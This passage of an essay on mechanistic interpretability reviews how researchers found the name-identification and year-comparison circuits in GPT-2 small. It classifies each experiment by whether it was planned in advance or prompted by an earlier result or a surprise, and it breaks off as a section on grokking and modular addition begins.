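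Wang and colleagues summarise the algorithm in three steps: find all the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. The circuit is now very well known. Haklay and colleagues found that GPT-5 could reproduce much of it from memory, down to individual heads, although it misattributed the work to Anthropic.

### Working back from the output

The team found it easiest to start at the logits and trace the circuit backwards. In the paper, each stage starts with a path-patching sweep, followed by attention plots and other tests of the heads found in the sweep. The actual work probably followed a less tidy order, since the researchers have said informally that attention patterns gave them much of their early intuition.

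The first sweep replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a matching sentence with three unrelated names. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 made the logit difference fall sharply, so these heads normally push towards "Mary". Patching 10.7 or 11.10 made it rise, so these heads normally push away from "Mary".

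The researchers then examined the first three heads, which on average put 59% of their attention on the right name. The more a head attended to a name, the more its output pointed towards that name's logit (a correlation above 0.81). Both results fit a head that copies whatever name it attends to, but in both, the head's own attention pattern determined which name it read. A third test removed this dependence by simulating a head that attended to one name alone. The researchers took the residual stream at that name, just after the first MLP layer, and multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices. When they converted the result to logits, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for all three heads, against less than 20% for an average head.

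The two opposing heads passed the same tests with the sign reversed. With their matrices negated, they scored 98%, against 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads make the model less confident, since training heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found a similar circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium, but its one active negative head seemed to directly lower the model's score for the subject's name, which would help the model get the answer right. Although the sweep had located the two opposing heads at once, their purpose remained a guess.

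The team next looked for what makes the name movers attend to Mary. A name mover takes input through its queries, keys and values, and the team ruled out the last two by argument. The values seemed only to carry the copied name. The keys at "Mary" come from early in the sentence, so they probably held little information relevant to the task. That left the queries, which the head forms at the last word. Using a path-patching sweep into the queries, the team found four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When they patched all four at once, the name movers' attention shifted from Mary towards the first "John".

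### Which name, or which place?

These four S-inhibition heads put about half of their attention on the second "John". They could be passing on the name ("avoid John") or its earlier position ("avoid the second name in the sentence"). Both signals identify the same name in any ordinary sentence, so the researchers built altered sentences to separate their effects. They then ran the model on the original sentence, but replaced the four heads' output with what those heads produced on one of the altered sentences. The names below are only for illustration.

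| Sentence supplying the heads' output | Token signal | Position signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | original | original | 3.55 |
| Anna and Tom … Tom | unrelated | original | 2.45 |
| John and Mary … Mary | inverted | original | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John | original | inverted | −0.99 |
| Tom and Anna … Tom | unrelated | inverted | −1.96 |
| Mary and John … Mary | inverted | inverted | −3.16 |

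The fourth row is the striking one. The heads still carry the right name to avoid, yet the model now slightly prefers "John", because the position they carry is wrong. The six results fit a simple sum fairly well:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $s_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $s_{\text{tok}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or inverted token signal. The average error is 7% of the original logit difference. The position signal counts for more than twice as much as the token signal. The researchers also tried output from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the two mentions of "John". The logit difference hardly changed (3.57 against 3.56), which suggests that the position signal encodes relative distance rather than absolute position.

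### Induction heads as pointers

The S-inhibition heads do not attend to the first "John", so some other head must write that name's position at the second "John", where they do attend. The team looked for heads that affected the S-inhibition heads through their queries, keys or values. No head had a significant effect through the queries. The strongest effects came through the values, from four heads. Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second "John" back to the first. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to the word after the first "John", as induction heads do. Three more heads with less distinct attention patterns, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, acted through the keys.

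Induction heads depend on previous-token heads, so the researchers looked for these by path patching into the induction heads' keys, and found heads 2.2 and 4.11. Both also had the highest previous-token scores in the model in a separate test on repeated random tokens. In the same test, heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five with the highest induction scores, and 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three at attending to an earlier copy of the current token. Head 0.10 did not score high on this test. The researchers examined its attention on ordinary web text and found that it mostly attends to the current token, but attends to the earlier copy when the current token is a repeated name.

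The induction heads' role here was unexpected, because Olsson and colleagues had described them as raising the logit of whatever token followed the current one last time. In the example, the word after the first "John" is "went", which doesn't help to choose between Mary and John. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads and the duplicate-token heads supplied the position signal. When they patched in the heads' output from sentences with an altered position, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Output from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. The heads were therefore passing on the position of the first "John" and almost no information about the name itself.

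A head's score on a standard test can mislead researchers about what the head does in a particular circuit. A fixed set of tests that included the random-token test would have correctly identified 5.5 and 6.9 as induction heads, but anyone who then applied the textbook description of induction heads would have got their role in this circuit wrong. The team did not work out how the heads compute the position signal.

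### An average that gave away the answer

The paper's knockouts use averages over three-name sentences. It presents this choice as part of the method, but the researchers adopted it only after an experiment had gone wrong. They report that earlier versions of the work averaged over ordinary task sentences, separately for each template.

Knocking out the duplicate-token and induction heads with the old averages had little effect, even though the proposed circuit needs them to detect the repeated name. This happened because every ordinary task sentence repeats a name. Averaging over many of these sentences deletes information about which name is repeated but keeps the fact that one is, and later heads could still use that fact. The new averages come from sentences with three different names, so they delete both pieces of information. With the new averages, removing the three duplicate-token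 heads from the isolated circuit leaves a logit difference of only 0.60, and removing the four induction heads leaves 0.97.

A set of experiments fixed in advance and using the old averages would have returned precise numbers for every head, but the numbers for these heads would have been misleading. Noticing this required a reason to think the heads mattered. Including activation patching from other sentences could have provided one, because the two methods would have disagreed. Someone would still have had to work out that the reference sentences caused the disagreement.

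### The model that kept working

The study's most famous surprise, used earlier to illustrate the labels, was that the model lost only 5% of the logit difference without its three name movers. When the team repeated the first sweep on the damaged model, heads that had pushed slightly towards the right name now pushed towards it the most. The negative heads pushed against it less, and one of them, 10.7, now pushed towards it.

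The researchers set aside the heads already in the circuit and, from the others that now helped, kept the eight whose effect exceeded 2%, a cut-off they call arbitrary. Four of these eight backup heads behave much like name movers, and two attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 favours the subject, and head 9.7 attends to the second "John" and writes against it.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) later measured how much each head contributes to this self-repair by comparing the head's effect on the logit difference before and after the name movers are removed. The two negative heads account for 39% of it, so much of the self-repair comes from these heads opposing the correct name less. The other backup heads use a different mechanism.

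Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair comes from *dropout*, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might encourage the network to develop backups. A reply in the discussion of *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, a recorded conversation with three of the paper's authors, describes a test on GPT-Neo, which was apparently trained without dropout. On repeated random tokens, removing any of three induction-like heads slightly lowered the loss, so they seemed to hurt performance. But after a fourth such head was removed, removing those three raised the loss. Self-repair thus seems to occur without dropout, though the commenter judged it weaker.

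### How the circuit did on its tests

The backup heads also changed how the team judged its result. The obvious test of a circuit is *faithfulness*, which is whether it still does the task when everything else is knocked out. The gap between the full model's average logit difference and the isolated circuit's was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance.

Suppose, however, that a model contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough by itself. A researcher who finds one of them will measure perfect faithfulness and miss half the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore added a second criterion, *completeness*. For any set $K$ of heads in the circuit, the circuit without $K$ should perform about as well as the model without $K$, which means that

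$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. Nobody can check every set, so the team sampled. Random sets gave small values, and so did removing one type of head at a time. A greedy search, which built up $K$ head by head to make the value as large as possible, reached 3.09. That is 87% of the original logit difference, by coincidence the same percentage as the headline figure for faithfulness. The worst sets mixed several types. One consisted of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The researchers could not interpret these sets and left them for future work.

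They also tested *minimality* by checking whether each head makes a difference in at least one setting. For most heads, removing the other heads of the same type first was enough to reveal a difference. Every head passed, but some changed the logit difference by little more than 1% of its original value.

Faithfulness alone does not show that a circuit is complete. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup heads, the negative heads and the three blurry ones, had a gap of only 0.1 from the full model, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. Random knockouts and knockouts by type showed that the simpler circuit was less complete, although the greedy search found large failures in both. A team that measured only faithfulness, and had not unexpectedly found the backup heads, would have had good reason to stop at 13 heads.

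Later, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* reported that more precise tests show the circuit to be much less faithful than the original figure indicated, and that the type of ablation affects which circuit scores best. Redwood developed a stricter method, *causal scrubbing*, which replaces internal values with values from other inputs wherever a hypothesis implies that the swap should not matter. When one of the paper's authors applied it to this circuit, leaving the MLP layers alone, about half of the logit difference remained. Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall that such scores, for this and other published explanations, made them more pessimistic about interpretability.

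### Sentences that repeat both names

If the model discards any name that occurs twice, it should make more errors when both names do. To test this, the researchers inserted a short sentence that mentions Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", before the part about John's gift. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%, and the average logit difference fell to 1.23. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. The researchers concede that, with enough effort, they could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

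The prediction was right in direction, but the three-step algorithm, taken literally, would discard both names and leave nothing to output. The model still picked the right name about three times in four. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the isolated circuit on similar sentences, which the original study had given only to the full model. The circuit did better than the model it was meant to explain, with a logit difference of 2.72 against the model's 2.12. With three mentions of Mary, the difference was 3.17 for the circuit and 1.23 for the model.

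The advantage came from how researchers isolate a circuit. In the published circuit, the duplicate-token and induction heads receive information about repetition only at the second "John", the only position where it mattered in the original sentences. The knockouts replace these heads' outputs at every other position, including the second "Mary", with averages. The isolated circuit therefore never detects that Mary is also repeated, and it always suppresses John. The full model lacks this advantage because none of its outputs are replaced. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on these sentences, they found all the same heads, with 92% of the connections in common when Mary was mentioned twice and 85% when she was mentioned three times.

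So the list of heads carried over to new sentences much better than the account of what they do. Finding this out did not depend on a surprise, because researchers could have planned in advance to run both the model and the circuit on several kinds of sentence. They would have had to find the circuit first, though, so the test could have been a scripted second step but not part of a set of experiments run at the start.

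### What the team left out

The largest omission is the MLP layers. Wang and colleagues concentrated on attention heads because only these move information between positions, which the task requires. In a few checks on the MLP layers, knocking out the first reversed the sign of the logit difference, while knocking out any other single layer did little. Knocking out the other eleven together gave a logit difference of −1.1, about as bad as losing the first. Single knockouts alone would therefore have missed that the model needs those eleven layers as a group. The paper does not explain what they contribute.

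This limit would matter more in other models. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda relays a suggestion from Arthur Conmy, one of the paper's authors, to study GPT-Neo, which is the same size as GPT-2 small but performs the task by composing MLP layers. A method built around attention heads might find little there.

The attention of the S-inhibition heads is also unexplained. The team suspected that many components each contribute a little to it, which is hard to trace with any method that looks for large single effects. The researchers did not have time to check the weights of the duplicate-token and induction heads, as Elhage and colleagues had done for induction heads in toy models. Nearly every result is an average, but the logit difference varies between sentences by about 40%, for reasons the team could not identify, and different templates may well use slightly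 different circuits.

### Which experiments depended on which

The labels below are again an outside reading. "Duplicate detectors" stands for the duplicate-token and induction heads together.

| Experiment | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference and accuracy on the task | Fixed in advance | Defines the behaviour |
| Direct effect of every head on the logits | Fixed in advance | Covers all heads |
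| Attention of the name movers | Aimed by a result | The sweep picked the heads |
| Name movers' attention against their output | Aimed by a result | Tests whether they copy |
| Copy scores of the name movers | Aimed by a result | Tests copying without the attention step |
| Negative heads' attention against their output | Aimed by a result | The sweep picked the heads |
| Reversed copy scores of the negative heads | Aimed by a result | The sweep picked the heads |
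| Heads acting on the name movers' queries | Aimed by a result | Name movers are the target |
| Name movers' attention with S-inhibition heads patched | Aimed by a result | The query sweep picked the heads |
| Attention of the S-inhibition heads | Aimed by a result | The query sweep picked the heads |
| Six kinds of sentence for token and position signals | Aimed by a result | Asks what the S-inhibition heads write |
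| Longer openings with the same distance | Aimed by a result | Refines the position signal |
| Heads acting on the S-inhibition heads' inputs | Aimed by a result | S-inhibition heads are the target |
| Attention of the duplicate detectors | Aimed by a result | The previous sweep picked the heads |
| Induction test on repeated random tokens | Fixed in advance | A published test that covers all heads |
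| Previous-token scores on the same tokens | Fixed in advance | Known type of head, all heads covered |
| Duplicate-token scores on the same tokens | Aimed by a result | Attention patterns suggested the measure |
| Head 0.10 on web text | Prompted by a surprise | It had not shown up on random tokens |
| Heads acting on the induction heads' keys | Aimed by a result | Induction heads are the target |
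| Heads acting on the induction heads' queries | Aimed by a result | Checks a known variant of the mechanism |
| Token and position signals in the duplicate detectors | Aimed by a result | Looks for the source of a known signal |
| Knockouts with ordinary averages | Aimed by a result | The proposed circuit set the targets |
| Knockouts with three-name averages | Prompted by a surprise | The first knockouts did too little |
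| Knockout of all name movers | Aimed by a result | The first sweep picked the heads |
| Direct effect of every head after that knockout | Prompted by a surprise | The model had kept working |
| Attention and output of the backup heads | Aimed by a result | The repeated sweep picked the heads |
| Faithfulness of the circuit | Aimed by a result | Needs a proposed circuit |
| Completeness of the circuit | Prompted by a surprise | Backup heads had shown faithfulness to be too weak |
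| Minimality of the circuit | Aimed by a result | Needs a proposed circuit |
| Comparison with the 13-head circuit | Aimed by a result | Provides a baseline |
| Sentences that repeat both names | Aimed by a result | The circuit suggested the weak point |
| Knockout of each MLP layer | Fixed in advance | Covers all MLP layers |
| Direct effect of each MLP layer | Fixed in advance | Covers all MLP layers |
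| Knockout of all MLP layers but the first | Aimed by a result | Only the first had stood out |
| Direct effects of heads in GPT-2 medium | Fixed in advance | Same sweep on another model |

The first sweep counts as fixed in advance, even though it used path patching, which did not exist when the project began. No earlier result on the task determined its target, and Elhage and colleagues had already shown how to calculate each head's direct contribution to the logits, which could have served as a cruder substitute. The later sweeps are harder to replace with tools that existed then, because they measure one head's effect on a particular input of another head.

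Two of the random-token tests also count as fixed, although the team ran them to check heads it had already found. Both tests were of an existing type and scored every head in the model, so a fixed set could have included them from the start. A reader who classifies tests by the team's motive would call them aimed.

It is less clear whether the choice of the six kinds of sentence depended on earlier results. Someone had to suspect that a name's position might matter separately from the name itself, and the paper reports the two signals as a discovery. But it reports no unexpected result that led to the question, and the sentences vary only the names and their order, which are the obvious things to vary in a template with two names. A well-designed fixed set of experiments might have included patching every head from all six kinds. The circuit's redundancy would have made those results harder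 to interpret, since the clear results came from patching four heads together.

The table does not list the induction heads' pointer role as a surprise. The finding was surprising, but it answered the natural next question, already on the team's list, of where the position signal came from. The table does include head 0.10, a minor oddity, because it raised a new question. Head 0.10 hardly affects the account of the circuit, and a stricter reader would leave it out.

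In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested methods for rediscovering the backup heads. They ranked the model's heads by various scores and measured how well each ranking separated the eight known backup heads from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by their importance in the undamaged model reached at most 0.665. Comparing each head's importance before and after removing the three name movers reached 0.941. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave only 0.40, so the method depends on removing the right three.

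The weak result for the undamaged model applies to measures of importance. Attention plots would have done somewhat better, since four of the eight heads already looked like name movers before the knockout, but they would not have shown that the model relies on these heads when others fail. Once the name movers are known, the successful comparison needs no judgement, so a script that followed the rule "remove what you found and sweep again" could have caught the backup heads in 2022. Wang and colleagues already made a habit of checking for missed copies, which is half of that rule, and the unexpected 5% led them to the rest.

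## How was the circuit for comparing years found?

The third investigation used the same model, main tool and backward search as the name-picking study. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien (2023) asked how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model favours endings above 32, so in some sense it compares numbers. Hanna and Liu worked on this in REMIX, a month-long programme that Redwood Research first ran in the winter of 2022–23. Variengien, a co-author of the name-picking study, supervised them. Surprising results prompted few of the paper's experiments, and there are several possible reasons for that besides the inherited method.

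### A question with many right answers

A logit difference compares one right answer with one wrong one, but here every ending from 33 to 99 is right. The researchers therefore defined two other measures. If YY stands for the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ for the probability of the ending $y$, they are

$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y>YY} p_y - \sum_{y\le YY} p_y$$

$$\text{cutoff sharpness} = p_{YY+1} - p_{YY-1}$$

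The first metric ranges from −1 to 1 and measures whether the model compares the years correctly. The second measures how abruptly the probability rises at the start year. A model could compare correctly without an abrupt rise, but GPT-2 small has one, and the researchers wanted to see whether their interventions preserved it.

The test sentences came from one template, with 120 nouns for things that can last, such as "war" and "pilgrimage". Some years had to be left out because of how GPT-2's tokenizer splits text. For example, "1700" is a single token, so "17" followed by "00" never appears in training and GPT-2 doesn't learn to predict it. On 10,000 sentences, the average probability difference was 81.7% and the average cutoff sharpness was 6.0%. Probabilities fell again for years 15 to 20 years after the start year, probably because the events in the training text seldom lasted longer.

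For patching, Hanna and colleagues copied each sentence and changed the last two digits of the start year to 01. Given the 01 sentence, a component that normally makes endings above 32 more likely will instead do so for endings above 01, many of which are wrong for the original sentence. Nothing else in the sentence changes, so patching detects only information about the start year. However, the 01 sentences aren't perfectly neutral, because head 7.10, which turned out to be in the circuit, attends rather little to the start year when it ends in 01.

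### From the output back to the start year

In the first sweep, the researchers path-patched the direct contribution of each of the 144 heads and 12 MLP layers to the logits, one component at a time. MLP layers 8 to 11 and head 9.1 stood out. A sweep over heads alone, like most of those in the name-picking study, would have missed the four MLP layers.

MLP layers can't look back at earlier positions, so another component has to bring the start year to the last word. To find it, the researchers worked backwards through the MLP layers, starting with the last:

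1. MLP 11 relied mostly on the three MLP layers before it.
2. MLP 10 affects the logits both directly and through MLP 11, so they patched both routes together. It relied mostly on MLPs 8 and 9.
3. MLP 9 relied mostly on MLP 8 and head 9.1.
4. MLP 8 relied on six heads in layers 5 to 8, namely 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11.

Each sweep depended on the one before, but the researchers could have written down the rule for ordering them at the start: take the latest MLP layer not yet examined, sweep everything that feeds it, and keep what stands out. Apart from deciding what "stands out" means, this part of the study was close to scripted.

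The resulting circuit has four MLP layers and seven heads. Haklay and colleagues, who also include head 6.1, sort the components into two roles: heads that identify the start year and MLP layers that compute "greater than". The name-picking circuit, by comparison, has seven types of head.

The researchers also traced where the heads get the year. Patching the heads' values with the 01 sentences destroyed the circuit's performance, while patching their queries and keys reduced it by only 15%. The values depended mainly on MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in the first layer. In an early version of the paper, the researchers did not test this longer circuit because the computation was too large, but a later version reports a probability difference of 71.5% for it.

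### How well the circuit does alone

To test the shorter circuit, Hanna and colleagues gave the real sentence only to the routes in the circuit and the 01 sentence to everything else. This is a demanding test, because most of the model receives input that pushes it towards wrong answers. The probability difference was 72.7%, which they report as 89.5% of the original (dividing the two published averages gives 89.0%). When they swapped the two inputs, the probability difference fell to −36.6%. A negative score is expected here, because a circuit that receives "1701" favours years soon after 1701, which are too early for most of the real start years.

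Oddly, the isolated circuit had a higher cutoff sharpness in the first test (8%) than the full model (6.0%), and the longer circuit's was higher still (10.5%). Something outside the circuit apparently blurs the cutoff, but the paper does not investigate what.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tested the circuit more strictly. The circuit was more faithful than random sub-networks containing 90% of the model, so its success was not due to chance. But about half of its connections could be removed without any loss of faithfulness, so it was far from minimal. The paper also casts doubt on reverse tests such as the one that gave −36.6%. Replacing the original values with values from another prompt did less damage when done throughout the model than when done only in the circuit, so the size of the damage is a poor guide to how much of the mechanism a circuit contains.

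### A diagonal where a triangle should be

To learn what the components do, the researchers first plotted the heads' attention. At the last word, the heads in the circuit attend to the start year. The researchers then applied the logit lens to each component's output and plotted the results as a grid, with a row for each start year and a column for each possible ending. The heads' grids show a diagonal, which means that their outputs raise the logit for the start year itself. A component that compares years should instead show a triangle, because it would raise the logits for all endings above the start year.

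MLPs 9 and 10 showed the triangle. MLP 11 showed roughly the same pattern, but only for about the first 50 years after the start. MLP 8 showed a diagonal, although the sweep had ranked it among the components with the largest direct effects. The researchers suspected that MLP 8 works mainly through the later MLP layers, so they patched its direct and indirect routes separately. They also report the split between direct and indirect effects for the other layers.

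| Layer | Pattern in the logit lens | Loss of performance, direct route patched | Loss of performance, indirect routes patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | diagonal | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | triangle | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | triangle | 56% | 16% |
| MLP 11 | triangle, about 50 years wide | not given | no such route |

The split supports their suspicion about MLP 8 but does not show what MLP 8 adds to the year information that the heads already supply.

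### How the MLP layers might compare numbers

Hanna and colleagues state that they have no conclusive answer to how the MLP layers compare years. The first of their two approaches was to look for useful structure in the layers' inputs using *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Plotted along the top two directions, the inputs to MLP 8 lay clockwise in order of start year. The output of head 7.10 had the same order, but the output of head 7.8, which is not in the circuit, did not. GPT-2's starting vectors for the year tokens were already mostly in order, with 02 to 09 in a separate cluster, so the heads need not create the order themselves.

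The orderly representation of years looked like a promising explanation of how the model compares them, since work on toy models had linked similar number representations to arithmetic. But when the researchers ablated the directions they had found, performance hardly changed. The model does represent the years in order, but it doesn't depend on those directions alone. Without the ablation, the plots would have been persuasive evidence for an explanation that may be wrong.

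The other approach was to study the neurons of MLP 10. The researchers patched the direct contribution of each of its 3,072 neurons and found that most had almost no effect. None of the important ones compares years, and the architecture explains why. Setting aside the final normalisation, a neuron $n$ contributes to the logit of ending $y$

$$c_n(YY, y) = a_n(YY)\, d_n(y)$$

where $a_n$ is how active the neuron is for a given start year and $d_n$ is a fixed pattern over the endings. The start year can scale the pattern but can't move its cutoff. In matrix terms, each neuron supplies a grid of rank one, while a perfect triangle for the 97 start years has rank 97. Several neurons have to combine, and ten can only approximate the triangle.

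The ten most important neurons added together gave a rough triangle, and the top 100 or 200 gave a much sharper one. Individually, the ten have different effects. For example, the fourth raises late years whatever the start year, and the tenth lowers every ending when the start year falls in the last decade or so of the century. The logit lens ignores a normalisation step, so the researchers repeated the analysis by patching the neurons' direct routes, and only the magnitudes changed.

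These experiments show what the neurons write but not why each one is active only for some start years, which is the step where the comparison happens. They also cover only one of the three layers that show a triangle.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) made some progress on this. A *transcoder* is a substitute for an MLP layer, trained to give the same output using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In a transcoder for MLP 10, the features that varied most across start years each respond to a range of years and raise the endings that follow it. A handful of these features recovered most of the performance, while doing the same with the original neurons took many more of them. The account is approximate because even the complete transcoder performed worse than the real layer. One feature that raised all endings about equally made the results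 worse until the researchers removed it.

A similar arrangement appears in a newer model on a related task. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba, gives the larger of two numbers. One attention head copies the first number to the position of the second, where the two add up in the residual stream:

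$$x = v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2)$$

Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are two nearly perpendicular directions, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ give the two numbers' positions along $v_1$ and $v_2$, respectively. Neurons in the next MLP layer handle limited ranges of the two numbers, and neurons one layer later combine these partial results into a nearly perfect comparison. Freezing twelve neurons across these two layers greatly weakened the effect of patching the two directions.

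Qwen's representations of numbers also lie on a curve when plotted by principal components, yet changing a number's position along a single straight direction was enough to change the answer. Where changing the principal components had little effect, Hindupur and colleagues used a method that searches for directions that change the output when replaced. GPT-2 may also compare years using directions along which its activations vary too little to dominate a principal component plot. Nobody has shown this for GPT-2, and the Qwen experiments show only that changing these directions is enough to change the answer, not that the model needs them.

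Other comparisons may be less tidy. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) gave newer models pairs such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. The models did not seem to convert both to the same unit. For close pairs, two crude cues (which numeral is larger and which unit is larger) predicted 76% of the variation in one model's preferences, while the true difference in length predicted only 2%.

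### Prompts that trigger the circuit wrongly

The researchers then tested whether they had found a circuit for "greater than" or only for one template. They first tried other prompts that call for a larger number, including one about prices, "The price of that necklace ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17". GPT-2 gave sensible endings to this prompt and to a reworded sentence about dates, and the isolated circuit recovered over 90% of GPT-2's performance on both.

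A plain sequence of rising numbers, "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17", was harder. GPT-2 still did well, but the circuit recovered only 67.8% of the probability difference. Further path patching showed that MLP 8 was now also relying on MLP 7, which in turn relied on heads 6.1 and 7.11. With these three components added, the figure rose to 90.3%. (An earlier version of the paper gives 52.7% and 82.8%.)

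The model failed on other prompts. For "1732 is smaller than 17", it always repeated the start year, although its greater-than circuit could have produced a correct answer. For a decreasing sequence, its predictions spread about evenly around the last number. In these cases it relied on entirely different heads and MLP layers.

GPT-2 predicted larger years even when the prompt called for a smaller one. In "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the answer should be below 32, but the model predicted years above it. It made the same mistake with a war that lasted from one year BC to another. The circuit again accounted for over 90% of the behaviour, and patching its components improved the answers. So "greater than" describes what the circuit outputs better than it describes when the circuit is active. Hanna and colleagues guess that a small model has no spare capacity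 for the rarer task of counting down, and caution that they tried too few prompts to say how far the circuit generalises.

A fixed list of prompts could have revealed these failures, because writing prompts that mention a war's end before its start doesn't require knowing the circuit. But linking the wrong answers to the circuit required finding the circuit first.

### Which experiments depended on which

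As before, the labels are an outside reading and not the researchers' own.

| Experiment | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both measures on the original task | Fixed in advance | Defines the behaviour |
| Direct effect of every head and MLP layer | Fixed in advance | Covers all components |
| Components acting through MLP 11 | Aimed by a result | The first sweep picked the layer |
| Components acting through MLP 10 | Aimed by a result | The first sweep picked the layer |
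| Components acting through MLP 9 | Aimed by a result | The first sweep picked the layer |
| Components acting through MLP 8 | Aimed by a result | The first sweep picked the layer |
| Real sentence in the circuit only | Aimed by a result | Needs a proposed circuit |
| 01 sentence in the circuit only | Aimed by a result | Needs a proposed circuit |
| Attention of the circuit's heads | Aimed by a result | The sweeps picked the heads |
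| Logit lens on the heads | Aimed by a result | The sweeps picked the heads |
| Logit lens on MLPs 8 to 11 | Aimed by a result | The sweeps picked the layers |
| Direct and indirect effects of MLP 8 | Prompted by a surprise | It showed a diagonal, not a triangle |
| The same split for MLPs 9 and 10 | Aimed by a result | Extends the test of MLP 8 |
| Principal components of MLP inputs and head outputs | Aimed by a result | The sweeps picked the components |
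| Principal components of the starting vectors | Fixed in advance | Depends on no earlier result |
| Ablation of the principal components | Aimed by a result | Tests whether the order matters |
| Direct effect of each neuron in MLP 10 | Aimed by a result | Earlier tests picked the layer |
| Logit lens on single neurons | Aimed by a result | The neuron sweep picked them |
| Logit lens on sums of neurons | Aimed by a result | The neuron sweep ranked them |
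| Patching of the top neurons' direct routes | Aimed by a result | Checks the logit lens |
| Heads' values patched, against queries and keys | Aimed by a result | The heads are the target |
| Attention of head 7.10 by start year | Aimed by a result | The sweeps picked the head |
| Components acting on the heads' values | Aimed by a result | The heads are the target |
| Components acting through MLPs 0 to 3 | Aimed by a result | The previous sweep picked the layers |
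| Test of the longer circuit | Aimed by a result | Needs a proposed circuit |
| GPT-2's answers to other prompts | Fixed in advance | Needs no knowledge of the circuit |
| Direct effects of all components on other prompts | Fixed in advance | Same sweep on new sentences |
| Circuit test on other prompts | Aimed by a result | Needs a proposed circuit |
| Search for missing parts on the number sequence | Prompted by a surprise | The circuit had recovered too little |
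| Test of the enlarged circuit | Aimed by a result | Checks the added parts |

Both surprises are mild. The first sweep had already measured the direct effect of MLP 8, and a careful planner could have listed the split into direct and indirect effects for all twelve MLP layers. The search on the number sequence follows a rule that anyone might write beforehand, which is to trace again if the circuit recovers too little. Computing time would not have been much of an obstacle to a broader set of experiments, since all the final ones together took less than 24 hours on one A100 graphics processor.

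### Inherited method or simpler task?

Two of the 30 experiments in the year-comparison study were prompted by a surprise, compared with four of 35 in the name-picking study. Classifying just one experiment differently would change this comparison considerably, so it is more useful to look at what became of the four surprises in the name-picking study.

One was the misleading average. The 01 sentences avoid that problem by replacing the start year itself. Variengien had worked on both studies, so this lesson may have carried over, although the paper does not say so. Another was head 0.10, which was found through a check against known types of head that this study did not include. The remaining two were the backup heads and the completeness test they inspired. Hanna and colleagues never removed part of the circuit and repeated the sweep, so they could not have found backups of that kind. They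 also did not test minimality, as Wang and colleagues had, and later work found that the circuit fell short of being minimal. They plausibly avoided one surprise by learning from the earlier study, and they may have missed others because they ran fewer of the checks that reveal them.

Hanna and Liu clearly took path patching from earlier work, so they could plan around it from the first day. The early part of their study therefore looks more like a procedure, but that procedure exists only because an earlier team had worked without one.

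The year task was also easier than name-picking, though Redwood had already been choosing easy tasks. *Help out Redwood Research's interpretability team by finding heuristics*, a public call for behaviours to study, asked for tasks with a simple heuristic that GPT-2 small already follows, and gave name-picking as an example. The year task is simpler still at the level of components, because one number has to move from one place to another and no component has to detect a repetition. Some of this simplicity comes from counting an MLP layer as one component. The difficult part of the task happens inside those layers, where the explanation is weakest.

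The number sequence comes closest to separating the two explanations. Only the prompt changed, while the model, the researchers and the method stayed the same, yet the circuit immediately proved incomplete. This suggests the method does not prevent surprises when the task gets harder. The opposite comparison would require a team without path patching to analyze the year task, and none has.

The published record may also make the work look more orderly than it was. Redwood's training material for REMIX, *an introduction to language model interpretability*, includes the advice to present a discovery as "a minimal succession of experiments" that rules out rival hypotheses. According to the paper's contribution statement, Hanna and Liu ran the initial experiments together, and Hanna then developed and ran the final set in the paper. If surprises in the initial experiments shaped the final set,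 the table would not show them.

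## How was the algorithm for modular addition found?

The fourth investigation began with a puzzling result that researchers at OpenAI reported in January 2022. A small transformer could memorise its training examples, do badly on all others for a long time, and then suddenly get those right as well. The researchers named this *grokking*. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tried to explain it by working out how one such network adds two numbers modulo 113.

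The network is tiny and performs only this task, so the team had little to localise. Almost all of their work went into explaining how the network performs it, which makes this study a useful test of whether a fixed list of experiments could explain a circuit as well as locate it.

### A network that memorises first

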